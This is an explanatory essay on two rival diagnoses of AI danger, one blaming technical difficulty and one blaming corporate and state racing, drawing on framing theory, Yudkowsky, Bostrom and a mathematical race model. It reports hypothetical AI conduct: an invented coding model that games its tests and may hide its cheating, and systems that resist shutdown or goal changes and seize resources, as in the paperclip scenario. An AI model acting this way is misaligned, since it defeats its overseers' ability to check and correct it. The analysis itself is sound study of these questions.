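# Who or what is to blame for AI danger: technical difficulty and corporate racing as rival diagnoses

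## What a diagnosis of AI danger contains

Since about 2000 a growing number of people have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. At first they were a handful of researchers and philosophers, later joined by campaigners, company executives and former employees. They have never agreed on what makes the technology dangerous. Some say that nobody knows how to give a powerful system the right goals, however careful its builder is. Others say that companies racing one another skip the care the work needs. Both views have circulated since the early years, and the first never went away. A common account of the movement's history, in which the second view replaced the first, is therefore too simple.

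Two terms come up constantly in these arguments. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. The word covers only the match between intended goals and pursued ones, so an aligned system can still do harm if the people directing it want harm. A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. (A model, here, is the trained program itself, the thing that produces the answers in a chatbot.)

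### Three framing tasks

Sociologists who study protest use *framing* to mean the work a movement does to give events a meaning that will win supporters, sway bystanders and discourage opponents. David Snow and Robert Benford divided this work into three tasks in 1988, and their review of the research that followed, *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow 2000), restated them. *Diagnostic framing* is the account of what the problem is and who or what caused it. *Prognostic framing* is the proposed solution, with a plan for reaching it. *Motivational framing* is the reason for people to act themselves. A campaigner who says that AI companies are building systems they cannot control is offering a diagnosis. Demanding a ban on the largest training runs would be prognostic framing, and urging people to phone their senators before Thursday would be motivational framing.

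In *Framing Social Movements on Social Media*, Mendelsohn, Vijan and colleagues (2024) counted these tasks separately in 1.85 million tweets from 2018 and 2019 about guns, immigration and LGBTQ rights, using software trained on 6,000 hand-labelled tweets. Movement organisations gave a much larger share of their attention to solutions and calls to action than journalists and ordinary citizens did. Diagnosis was more common in replies than in original posts. The study covered mostly long-running American disputes and did not include AI. Still, the pattern suggests that a campaign's official demands may be a poor guide to what it sees as the cause of the problem.

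The causes that activists identify matter because they tend to limit which solutions the activists treat as reasonable. Benford and Snow cite several case studies of this tendency, though they say the question remains an empirical one.

People who agree that a problem exists often disagree about its cause. Benford and Snow's main example is the 1980s movement against nuclear weapons, which Benford had studied. Its member groups all feared nuclear war but fought bitterly over whether the chief cause was moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated international order, the United States, the Soviet Union, or both superpowers. Much of the later dispute about AI concerns similar causes: a technology that escapes its makers' control, an industry that profits from it, and two rival states.

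Benford and Snow also distinguish between kinds of dispute within a movement. In a *frame dispute*, members disagree about what is true, including what caused the problem and what would solve it. In a *frame resonance dispute*, they disagree about how to present the truth to win the most support. This distinction matters for the claim that AI campaigners moved from one diagnosis to another. Someone who spoke of badly specified goals in 2014 and of reckless companies in 2023 may have changed her mind about the cause, or she may have kept her opinion and noticed that audiences find companies easier to understand. Her public statements would look the same either way, so a change of message is weak evidence of a change of belief.

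### Cause and blame

Definitions of diagnostic framing usually combine cause and blame. Mendelsohn and colleagues, for example, include problems, their causes and who is responsible in a single category. For AI, it helps to separate them. A *causal attribution* is a claim about what produces a harm, whether or not anyone is at fault, as in "the brakes failed". *Blame* is a causal attribution that also claims an identifiable party acted wrongly and could have acted otherwise, as in "the garage skipped the inspection".

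In "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone sorted the causes that people allege in politics into four kinds. *Developing Causal Stories*, a section of an open textbook on public administration, gives examples of each, drawing on a later book of hers.

- **Accident** is fate or bad luck, as with hurricanes and floods.
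- **Intent** is harm that someone caused knowingly. The textbook's cases include firms that chose profit over pollution control, and cigarette makers who went on selling after they had evidence of the damage.
- **Inadvertence** is the unintended result of a well-meant policy. An American school law of 2001 aimed to close gaps in achievement, and teachers responded by teaching to the test.
- **Mechanical cause** involves things that have no will of their own, which people design, program or train to produce certain results. It also takes in people who carry out someone else's will automatically.

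The textbook illustrates mechanical cause with a false missile warning that Hawaii sent to its residents in 2018. A person had made the mistake, but officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system. Blaming a machine can draw attention away from the people who run it.

A harmful AI system fits at least three of these kinds. A developer who trained it with care and got a result nobody wanted will call the harm inadvertent. An engineer may give a mechanical account, in which the system did what its training had shaped it to do. A critic who says the company knew of the fault and sold the product anyway is alleging intent, in the same sense as with the cigarette makers. Stone argued that people in politics always have a choice of causes to act on, and that each choice assigns responsibility and the burden of reform to different people.

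People may respond more readily to some of these stories than to others. In *Talking Politics*, the sociologist William Gamson (1992) described an *injustice frame*, a form of moral indignation that supports collective action, and held that it depends on an awareness of "motivated human actors" who are partly responsible for the suffering. Without an adversary, he wrote, the target is likely to remain an abstraction, like hunger or disease. Polletta and Chen (2011) give similar advice in their survey of what makes a frame succeed: a clear "we" who suffer the injustice and an obvious "they" who are responsible for it. On this view, anyone who attributes AI danger to an unsolved problem in computer science starts at a disadvantage, because the problem has no motives.

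Ketelaars (2016), in *What Strikes the Responsive Chord*, tested the idea on 29 street demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom between 2009 and 2012. She and her colleagues split the organisers' leaflets into single claims and counted how many of 5,495 protesters repeated each claim, in their own words, in a survey about why they had come, who or what was to blame and what should happen next. About 35 per cent of respondents repeated the charge when organisers blamed a specific person, party or organisation, compared with 22 per cent for a general actor such as "banks" and 13 per cent for an abstract cause such as "privatization" or "the economic system". Respondents also repeated claims about problems and solutions more often when the claims touched people's daily lives (13 per cent) than when they were more abstract, technical or distant (7 per cent).

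These figures measure what people remember once they are already protesting, so they do not show that naming a culprit gets anyone to protest. The sample consisted of the most visible demonstrations of the period, and fewer than a third of the people who received a questionnaire returned it. Benford (1997), in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*, had already complained that he and his colleagues had failed to show that frames affect mobilisation, because they tended to start from successful movements and reason backwards to the slogans. Benford and Snow also found little support for the broadest form of Gamson's claim, that every movement needs an injustice frame, and they point to religious and self-help movements as likely exceptions. But they do find such frames nearly everywhere among movements that want political or economic change, which include most AI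 campaigners. A culprit probably makes a message easier to remember and repeat, but nobody has shown that a movement without one must fail.

Gamson chose nuclear power as one of his four topics partly because experts claimed special knowledge of it, but by the end of his research he had concluded that whether an issue is technical depends on how people frame it. The same is true of alignment. People can present the fact that nobody knows how to control AI systems as a description of the state of a science, or they can use it to accuse companies of building those systems despite knowing this.

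### The diagnoses stated

The *technical-difficulty diagnosis* is the view that AI is dangerous mainly because nobody knows how to make a powerful system pursue the intended goals, so even careful builders may fail. The arguments for it rely largely on the gap between what designers want and what they can specify. Taken alone, this view explains what causes the danger without assigning blame.

The *corporate-racing diagnosis* is the view that AI is dangerous mainly because competing companies cut safety work to stay ahead. Someone who holds this view may blame executives for choosing speed when they could have chosen otherwise, or may think that any company in the same position would do the same, so that competition is the cause and no one in particular is at fault. The second position appears in early theoretical models of the race.

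Because both definitions contain the word "mainly", people who say that companies are hasty rarely need to deny that the problem is hard, or the reverse. The disagreement is about which factor matters more, and one person can judge that differently at different times.

Politicians often use "race" to mean the *national race*, the idea that AI is a contest between states, usually the United States and China, in which slowing down is itself the danger. This idea shares the vocabulary of corporate racing (the lead, the rival close behind, the finishing line), but people who believe in it want their own side to speed up, whereas people who hold the corporate-racing diagnosis want companies to slow down. Listeners can therefore infer very little about a speaker's diagnosis from the word "race" unless they know who is racing and what the speaker fears.

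### A test to tell them apart

One way to separate technical difficulty from corporate racing is to ask whether AI would still be dangerous if the only company developing it had unlimited time, no impatient investors, and a staff that wanted above all to get it right. If it would, the problem is technical; if not, the cause is haste. Someone who thinks nations are racing to build AI will reject the premise, arguing that a hostile state will not wait for the careful developer.

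The test has to hold knowledge fixed, because unlimited time could include a century of research, which might solve alignment and remove the danger on either diagnosis. The developer may apply every method that people now know, for as long as it likes, but it makes no new discoveries. Without that restriction, the two diagnoses merge into the coherent position that the problem is hard, solving it will take a long time, and racing uses up that time.

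In an invented case, a company trains a model to write software and rewards it whenever its code passes a set of automatic tests. The model learns to cheat, sometimes by altering the tests and sometimes by writing code that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers without doing the work. Engineers notice some of this near the end of training and ask for three months to investigate. A rival has just announced a launch for the following month, so management brings the company's own release forward. A customer installs code the model wrote, and the code fails.

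People who hold the two diagnoses can agree on all the facts of this case and still explain it differently. Someone who blames technical difficulty will start with the training. The company wanted working software but could reward only passed tests, so the model learned to pass tests. Correcting the cheats the engineers caught might teach the model to cheat in ways they would miss. Someone who blames corporate racing will start with the management, who refused the engineers' request for time because of a competitor, even though the engineers had seen the fault.

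To tell the two diagnoses apart, we can ask what the company could have done with unlimited time and its existing methods. If three months would have been enough to find the cheating, write better tests and retrain the model, then the early release caused the harm, and the corporate-racing diagnosis is correct for this case. If the engineers still could not distinguish a model that had stopped cheating from one that had learned to hide it after three years of work, then waiting would not have protected the customer, and the problem was technical. A news report that a model cheated and went on sale early is compatible with both diagnoses. Choosing between them requires knowing whether an adequate fix existed at the time, which outsiders will seldom know and the company's own engineers may not know either.

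The test distinguishes between causes but does not determine who is to blame. Even if no amount of time would have helped, a critic can still blame the management for releasing a product that it knew it could not check.

### Uptake in words and uptake in remedy

People outside the movement can adopt a diagnosis in two ways. *Uptake in words* happens when a policymaker or journalist states the diagnosis as their own account of the cause. For example, a reporter does this by explaining an accident as the result of corporate greed, but not by merely quoting a campaigner on the subject. *Uptake in remedy* happens when a law, institution or policy acts on the party blamed in the diagnosis. For corporate racing, that party is the competing companies. Technical difficulty fits this definition less well, because it attributes the danger to missing knowledge and to everyone who builds without it,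 however careful they are. A government that acted on this diagnosis might fund research or forbid everyone from building past a certain point.

The remedy people pursue may not match the diagnosis they state, partly because a law needs somebody to obey it. A legislator may be convinced that alignment is an unsolved scientific problem, but she cannot solve it by passing a law. She can fund research or impose duties on the frontier labs. If she chooses the duties, her law will look as if she blames the companies. A minister may equally well denounce reckless companies in a speech and then found a research institute, because that provokes less opposition. Ordinary people can show a similar mismatch. Benford and Snow describe a survey of Dutch farmers who blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government or at politics in general.

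Some remedies also suit more than one diagnosis. A duty to test models before release makes sense if companies are skipping tests they know how to run, and equally if nobody can predict what a new model will do. The text of such a law is therefore poor evidence of what its drafters thought caused the danger. Their speeches, preambles and committee reports are better evidence.

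## 2000 to 2014: Blaming the difficulty of specifying goals

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might fail to give a machine the purpose they really wanted. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit, to solve this problem. Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out most of the technical-difficulty diagnosis as its supporters still state it, and they blamed almost nobody for the danger.

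### Planning for the programmers' mistakes

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked how to build a "Friendly" AI, one that would go on benefiting people after it had become far more intelligent than they are. In the scenario he thought most likely, a *seed AI*, a program designed to improve itself, would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly. For planning purposes, he assumed this would take weeks or hours. After that, nobody could correct the AI by force, so its makers had to get the first version right.

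Yudkowsky explained his approach with the example of a toll bridge. A cautious revenue forecaster assumes half as many drivers as expected, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to be cautious in the engineer's way, by assuming that the machine improves fast, that they cannot read its thoughts, and that they have made fundamental philosophical errors.

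Yudkowsky's assumption that programmers would make mistakes shaped the whole design. He separated the *content* of Friendliness (which decisions are right) from its *acquisition* (how the system learns what is right) and its *structure* (what makes the system want to learn it). He thought a list of rules without the other two was worse than useless, because the list would contain mistakes and the system had to be able to find and repair them. If a programmer mistypes an instruction and then corrects it, the system should treat her keystrokes as evidence of what she meant. Eventually it should treat her opinions in the same way, as the output of a mind that can be wrong. "Programmer error is nearly certain", he wrote, and the case for building such a system at all depended on showing that a good enough structure could survive it. Since he expected every programmer to make mistakes, he had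 little reason to blame a particular one for doing so.

Yudkowsky did consider competition. He wrote that a non-profit could add safeguards long before the system needed them, whereas researchers in a company might have little say over how much time went into safety. But he did not think rivals would gain much by neglecting safety. He expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the system, and he thought differences in funding or talent would outweigh a saving of that size. If he was right, competition is a minor problem.

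He allowed one exception, in which computing power became so abundant that crude methods, such as simulated evolution, could produce an AI that nobody had designed in detail. Safety work would then take up most of the effort, and a project that "cheated" by leaving it out would finish first. He guessed that humanity might survive if there were ten leading projects, but not if there were a hundred. One of the founding texts of the technical-difficulty diagnosis therefore includes, as a special case, the mechanism behind the corporate-racing diagnosis. Modern AI training, which relies on enormous amounts of computation, looks closer to his exception than to his main case.

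He also feared that opponents of technology would teach the public that AI itself was evil, and so discredit the research he wanted. He thought they could in theory do less harm by "demonizing AI researchers rather than AIs", as long as they were a little harsher on projects that ignored Friendliness. But he thought that hoping for such a knowledgeable and mature campaign verged on fantasy. He had therefore considered the option of naming human culprits by 2001, though he discussed what effect a campaign's message would have rather than who deserved blame.

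### Two ways to fail

In a mailing-list post of December 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that he had once been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligent systems. He went on to criticise a builder who assumes that all will be well, a description that could have fitted his younger self.

Yudkowsky (2006) described that builder in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a draft chapter for a collection that Oxford University Press published in 2008. It opens with the claim that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". Someone who knows that he cannot build a friendly AI can refrain from building one, so Yudkowsky worried about the person who wrongly believes that he can. Few people would knowingly press a button that destroyed the world, but they might press it if they believed it did something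 else.

Yudkowsky's companion chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), applies the same reasoning to those usually blamed. It argues that even "faceless corporations" and "reckless scientists" need a world in which to pursue profit or tenure, so if they destroyed it, they would probably do so by mistake. This is a good argument against the idea that a company would want human extinction. It is weaker against what people who blame corporate racing usually allege, which is that a company sees a small chance of catastrophe and goes ahead because a rival will go ahead anyway.

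The draft chapter on AI divides the possible mistakes into two kinds, though Yudkowsky admitted that the border between them is fuzzy. *Philosophical failure* is choosing the wrong target, so that even a system that works perfectly would help no one. *Technical failure* is building a system that does not work as its builder thinks it does.

Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure is a programmer who builds an AI to bring about communism, or any other political system the programmer favours. He pointed out that the first communists were idealists who had no Soviet Union to learn from. They valued human happiness and predicted that communism would produce it. An AI whose goal was happiness could change its plans if it discovered that the prediction was false, but an AI whose goal was communism would have no reason to, because its programmer had given it a means as its goal instead of the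 end. Yudkowsky insisted that people who cause huge catastrophes need not be evil or unusually stupid. He traced the programmer's error to a lack of technical knowledge.

He illustrated technical failure with a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about the United States Army. Researchers wanted a neural network (a program that learns from examples) to spot camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and kept the other half for testing. The network sorted all the unseen photographs correctly, but when the Pentagon tried it, it did no better than chance. All the tank photographs were from cloudy days and all the others were from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

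The researchers in the story were careful by the standards of their field, but their test failed because the test photographs had the same flaw as the training photographs. Yudkowsky applied the lesson to a proposal published in 2001 by Bill Hibbard, an American computer scientist. Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more powerful machines as their basic emotional values. While such a machine is weak, it can make people smile only by doing things that please them. A superintelligent one might instead fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces, if these satisfied its definition of happiness just as well. It would behave well throughout development and fail after its makers could no longer change it.

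Yudkowsky argued that a machine would not correct its code to match its programmers' intentions just because it knew what they meant. The code makes the machine what it is, so the machine would care about those intentions only if someone had worked out how to write code that made it care. An obvious attempt, such as making the programmer's satisfaction the goal, might lead a superintelligence to alter the programmer's brain until he was satisfied.

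The tank story alone would not pass the previous section's test, which is whether a developer with unlimited time and existing methods would still fail. The Pentagon found the fault by trying the network on new pictures, and patient researchers could have done the same. The argument for technical difficulty also needs the premise that developers cannot test in advance for the decisive change in conditions, when a system goes from being weaker than its makers to being stronger. Yudkowsky's assumption that ability will rise very fast supports that premise, and a slower rise would weaken it.

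### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard answered the same year in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), complaining that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one primitive kind of neural network. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour brings it reward, is a general framework that many algorithms can implement. Hibbard also found the smiling galaxy scenario contradictory, because it required a machine clever enough to rebuild the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny drawing from a human face.

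The two men had argued the point by e-mail that June, in an exchange that Hibbard (2006) preserved. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell the drawing from the face, but doubted that it would classify them as its makers would. A system might be trained with pictures of smiles as good examples and pictures of dogs, cats, boats and cars as bad ones, then be shown drawings of smiling faces, which were in neither group. One rule that fits all the training examples counts the drawings as smiles, and another excludes them. The new pictures don't show which rule the makers had in mind, and a more intelligent system has no more information about that than a less intelligent one.

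Hibbard replied that people constantly agree on how to classify things, and that a system rewarded for matching the human consensus would learn to match it. He had already given up on fixing in advance how a machine would recognize happiness, and now wanted it to keep learning. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, since the system might then count tiny loudspeakers saying "Yes! Good job!" as human agreement. Yudkowsky's argument was logically stronger, but Hibbard was predicting what learning systems would in fact pick up from people, and nobody in 2006 had a system that could test that.

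Hibbard, like Yudkowsky, thought the danger lay in how AI was designed. He wanted builders to give AI safe motives instead of restraining it with rules. He doubted that anyone could prove a system would stay friendly forever, and thought that making friendliness "more likely" was roughly the best anyone could do. In his reply, he did not discuss who would own these machines or profit from them. He took up ownership elsewhere. His web page, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, lists his 2008 paper "Open Source AI" and, in a 2020 entry, recommends a video about a "Technocratic Oligarchy" that might control political speech. The 2006 dispute was therefore not an early clash between people who blamed the technology and people who blamed its owners.

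### Drives, goals and paperclips

Yudkowsky's examples show how a builder might give a machine the wrong goal. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, recounts Omohundro's 2008 argument that a machine with almost any goal would develop *drives* that nobody had programmed. A system cannot achieve its goal if it no longer exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself. It also has reasons to acquire resources, improve itself, behave rationally and prevent people from changing its goal, since a system with a different goal would stop working towards the present one.

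Nobody is at fault in this account. It describes something close to what Deborah Stone calls a mechanical cause, except that the designers never intended the machine's behaviour.

Bostrom gave these ideas the names they still have. He called the tendency of different goals to favour the same intermediate steps *instrumental convergence*. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He was arguing against the comforting assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to want sensible or moral things, not claiming that bad goals are likely.

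A third term, *perverse instantiation*, describes a system that achieves the goal people gave it, but in a way they would hate. Burden explains it with Bostrom's best-known example, in which someone tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible. More factories mean more paperclips, and the fastest route is to turn the whole Earth, including its people, into a paperclip factory. People would try to stop this, and stopping would mean fewer paperclips, so the system has a reason to prevent them from interfering, even without hostility towards anyone.

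A system told to make only one million paperclips and then shut down safely could still have a reason never to stop. Suppose it scores 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, and it chooses whatever gives the highest expected score. After it makes and counts a million, the count might still be wrong because of a faulty sensor or a stray particle that flipped a bit in its memory. If the chance of a shortfall is one in a thousand, shutting down now has an expected score of 0.999. A second, independent count could cut that chance to one in a million and raise the expected score to 0.999999. A third count would raise it by less, but still by more than shutting down would. Because the score doesn't account for the steel and electricity used or the harm to the planet's inhabitants, the system always has a reason to keep checking, even if that means turning the planet into a machine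 for counting paperclips.

A designer could add that 99 per cent certainty is enough. This ends the counting but still allows plans that reach 99 per cent by, for instance, seizing every steelworks in the country. Each repair deals with a failure the designer has already imagined. Burden grants that enough refinement might eventually make the paperclip task safe, but tasks that matter more can go wrong in many more ways. A system told to end world hunger might kill people when they become hungry, and one told to cure cancer might experiment on people by force.

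Designing a machine that lets people switch it off is similarly difficult. Burden describes an analysis by Nate Soares and colleagues of how much a system should value letting people press its off switch. A system that values this too little resists, while one that values it too much has a reason to provoke people into pressing the switch. A system made indifferent to whether the switch is pressed may take large risks and arrange to be switched off unless the outcome is among the best.

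All these examples assume a system that maximises an expected score. Burden notes that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures we know of, do not obviously behave this way, and that it is unclear whether a very intelligent machine would have to. A system that stopped after making roughly a million paperclips would be much less dangerous. The paperclip argument shows how hard it is to write a safe goal for a perfect maximiser, and anyone who applies it to a real machine has to show that the machine resembles one.

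The example also gives readers no one to be angry with, since whoever gave the order only wanted stationery. This should make it a weak message, according to William Gamson's account of what moves people to protest. But Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which collected these arguments, got a fair amount of press coverage and praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Bostrom, who also wrote about races between developers, had found readers without giving them anyone to blame, though people who read a book won't necessarily join a protest.

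### Research first, then a safe machine

Yudkowsky argued in his 2006 draft that if the first very powerful system cannot be corrected afterwards, someone has to know how to make it safe before anyone builds it. He argued that the necessary mathematics would take years to develop and would not appear just because people needed it. Meanwhile, faster computers were reducing the understanding needed to build an AI without making a friendly one any easier to build. Waiting was therefore dangerous unless people used the time for the right research.

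He did not expect governments to help much. *Creating Friendly AI* compares a law requiring Friendliness to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code in well-separated parts. A programmer who does not understand the idea will write code that only looks modular, and a court will not be able to tell the difference. He expected politicians to choose rules that sounded tough but did not work, such as unbreakable commands like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He hoped instead that the brightest researchers would have the most advanced projects. That hope is reasonable if the main obstacle is understanding, but much weaker if those researchers work for managers in a hurry.

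Yudkowsky also rejected a proposal by Bill Joy, a prominent computer scientist who in 2000 had urged humanity to give up certain technologies, including AI. Joy wrote that "we" must relinquish them, and Yudkowsky answered that no such "we" existed. He argued that if the United States and most other countries banned AI, computers would keep improving until a country or group outside the ban could build it. By 2006 he had softened slightly. He would not argue for restricting supercomputers, but he would not spend much effort fighting such a rule either. He thought only "missing knowledge" separated the world from danger, and inspectors cannot stop knowledge from spreading.

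The remaining remedy was for people who understood the problem to build the machine themselves. *Creating Friendly AI* states that the Institute's goal is to deliberately create a self-improving seed AI, and names Yudkowsky as the likely lead researcher once coding began. The Institute would also send advisers to other projects, including commercial ones. Later publications put the aim more modestly. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes it as reducing the risk from an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines improve themselves faster and faster. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) recommended ways to raise the odds of a controlled explosion relative to an uncontrolled one.

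In October 2013 the organisation, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still had some ambition to build a safe machine itself. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records a meeting at which Yudkowsky explained that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". He said that MIRI did not have to be the one to build the safe machine, but he had never had much hope of rescuing another project on the brink of disaster by bringing it a set of results. That project's builders would need to have designed for safety from the start, with far more concern than he saw in any existing AI project.

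Two researchers at the meeting questioned this. Jacob Steinhardt thought that the more safety research people did, the later a developer could add safety to a system. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, imagined Google selling a vision system whose inner workings nobody could read, and doubted that an AI containing such parts would necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about parts that only perceived the world, but much less relaxed about parts that could change the system's own code. He distrusted extrapolation from tests, as he had in 2006, because ten thousand successes in simulation are weak evidence about the first attempt in reality if reality differs from the simulation. They disagreed about how hard the problem was and when a developer had to solve it, which is a dispute within the technical-difficulty diagnosis.

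By planning to build a safe machine before anyone else, MIRI became one more entrant in a race. Later members of the same community have argued about whether the plan was a mistake. *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI* says MIRI changed course mainly because of new evidence of how hard alignment is. In the same discussion, a participant lists problems that he thinks no project could avoid. A project's leading staff would probably end up able to seize enormous power. The project would also expose everyone to a danger that most people had not agreed to, and if it paused to ask them, someone else would build the machine in the meantime.

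### After language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from vast amounts of human writing, which neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom had pictured. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that these models therefore absorb human values along with human knowledge. It says the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them because training favours answers that users find both correct and good, and that they would avoid the paperclip disaster because they choose intermediate steps that seem plausible to people. Hibbard deserves some credit for his similar argument from consensus. But the paper's argument does not refute Bostrom, who claimed that intelligence and bad goals *can* go together, which may be true even if a training method usually keeps them apart. Companies also train models on tasks where a program checks the result, and rewarding a model for passing the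 check need not teach it any human values.

Other critics have challenged instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for an existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the thesis, and that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems offered since 2021 establish it. It is fairly easy to show that resources help with most goals, but much harder to show that a real system would go to catastrophic lengths to get them. Someone who accepted all of Thorstad's criticism could still believe that nobody knows how to give a machine the right goals, but would be less sure that giving it the wrong ones would be fatal.

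*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats the thesis as conditional: capability and goal-seeking make power useful in some circumstances, and how often a given model acts on that has to be measured. The paper tests saved stages in the training of OLMo-3, an openly published language model, on six kinds of task. Other models grade the answers, and the score is the share judged to show the predicted drives. The paper does not treat the philosophical objections as disposing of the safety concern, but it holds that people who predict these drives now have to look for them in actual systems, which Yudkowsky had no means of doing in 2001.

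## 2000 to 2019: The race as a problem without a culprit

Yudkowsky expected developers to gain little by neglecting safety. Others who warned about AI in the same years thought competition mattered much more, and by 2013 three of them had modeled mathematically how it could make sensible developers reckless. They attributed the recklessness to the developers' situation and did not blame anyone for it.

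### Joy on commerce and arms races

Yudkowsky rejected Bill Joy's call to give up certain technologies. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In his *Wired* magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, which for him included machines as intelligent as people.

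He contrasted these technologies with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century, which governments had developed in their own laboratories. Companies were developing almost all of the new technologies and expected to sell them. He wrote that people were pursuing them within global capitalism and its "manifold financial incentives and competitive pressures". He could easily imagine an arms race over them, which he called "perhaps the greatest risk" because such a race is very hard to end once it has begun.

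Joy's example was the atomic bomb. American physicists began work on it because they feared that Hitler would get one first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered, which Joy put down mainly to momentum. In 2000 there was no such enemy, and he thought people were driven instead by their habits, their desires, "our economic system, and our competitive need to know". He included himself, and had begun to wonder whether his own work on software was helping to build the technology that might replace humanity.

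Competition was only one of the causes Joy gave. He most feared things that copy themselves and small groups that could do enormous damage with knowledge alone. A slower and more careful industry would not remove either danger. He also held a version of the technical-difficulty diagnosis. After a career struggling to make software reliable, he believed people tend to overestimate their ability to design things. His 2000 magazine essay therefore includes both of the diagnoses that later became rivals, though he did not treat them that way.

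His remedy was for everyone to give up the most dangerous lines of research together, under an agreement with inspections like those for biological weapons but on a far larger scale. He also wanted scientists to promise to report violations. He expected companies to resist inspectors who wanted to see their trade secrets.

### States in a race

Competition soon became an argument against regulation. Several writers had proposed slowing AI down to leave time for safety. Some enthusiasts had replied that any such rule would fail because countries would compete to attract the work, and they sometimes pointed to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Carl Shulman, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, examined this comparison in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), which discussed how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons.

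Shulman and Armstrong took the comparison further in 2011, in a post outlining a longer paper. They were worried about a state whose machines began to improve themselves a few months before anyone else's. By the time a rival reached the same point, the leader might be many generations of technology ahead and able to disarm it. A lead of a few months is plausible, since the first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs at intervals of three to eight years. Shulman and Armstrong were less worried about robot weapons, because a country with slightly worse drones can still deter attack with nuclear missiles.

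Because only the winner would get the prize but an accident could kill everyone, Shulman and Armstrong described safety as a *collective action problem*, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. For example, a state could give its AI enough computing power to think much faster than people or to run as a great many copies. This would speed up research, but people would no longer be able to supervise it in detail. They also expected the states that were most optimistic about the risk, or cared least about it, to take the lead. A race would thus tend to favor the builder Yudkowsky had feared, who wrongly believes that he understands AI.

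They thought states had better reasons to sign a treaty on AI than on nuclear weapons, because every state would be in danger as soon as any of them built such a system. But an AI treaty would be harder to verify, because a bomb requires rare materials and large, conspicuous equipment, while AI research requires only skilled people and computers. A state that cheated successfully might also become too powerful for anyone to punish.

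The racers here are states, but Shulman and Armstrong wanted them to slow down, unlike the politicians who later invoked a *national race*. Companies came up only in a comment under the post, where a reader mentioned IBM and asked whether a corporate arms race also deserved consideration.

### The race in equations

Two years later Armstrong and Shulman, with Nick Bostrom, published a mathematical model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The racers in the model are "teams", which could be companies, countries or anyone else.

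Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and ranges from 0, when the team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

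The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score. That is a small advantage when capabilities range from 0 to 10, but when they range only from 0 to 0.5, it is enough to overtake any rival that takes full precautions.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build an AI. They predicted the teams' choices by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same safety level, *s*, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

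The benefit is a better chance of winning. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and µ, that chance rises by ε/µ, however many teams there are. Winning is worth *s* to the team, because its AI works with probability *s*. A rival's victory is worth only *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the expected benefit is ε*se*/µ.

The team is worse off only when it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. Its AI is then less likely to work by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

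While the benefit is larger, every team keeps cutting. They stop when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = µ/(*en*)

as long as µ is less than *en*. Above that point, skill matters so much that every team takes full precautions. Below it, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

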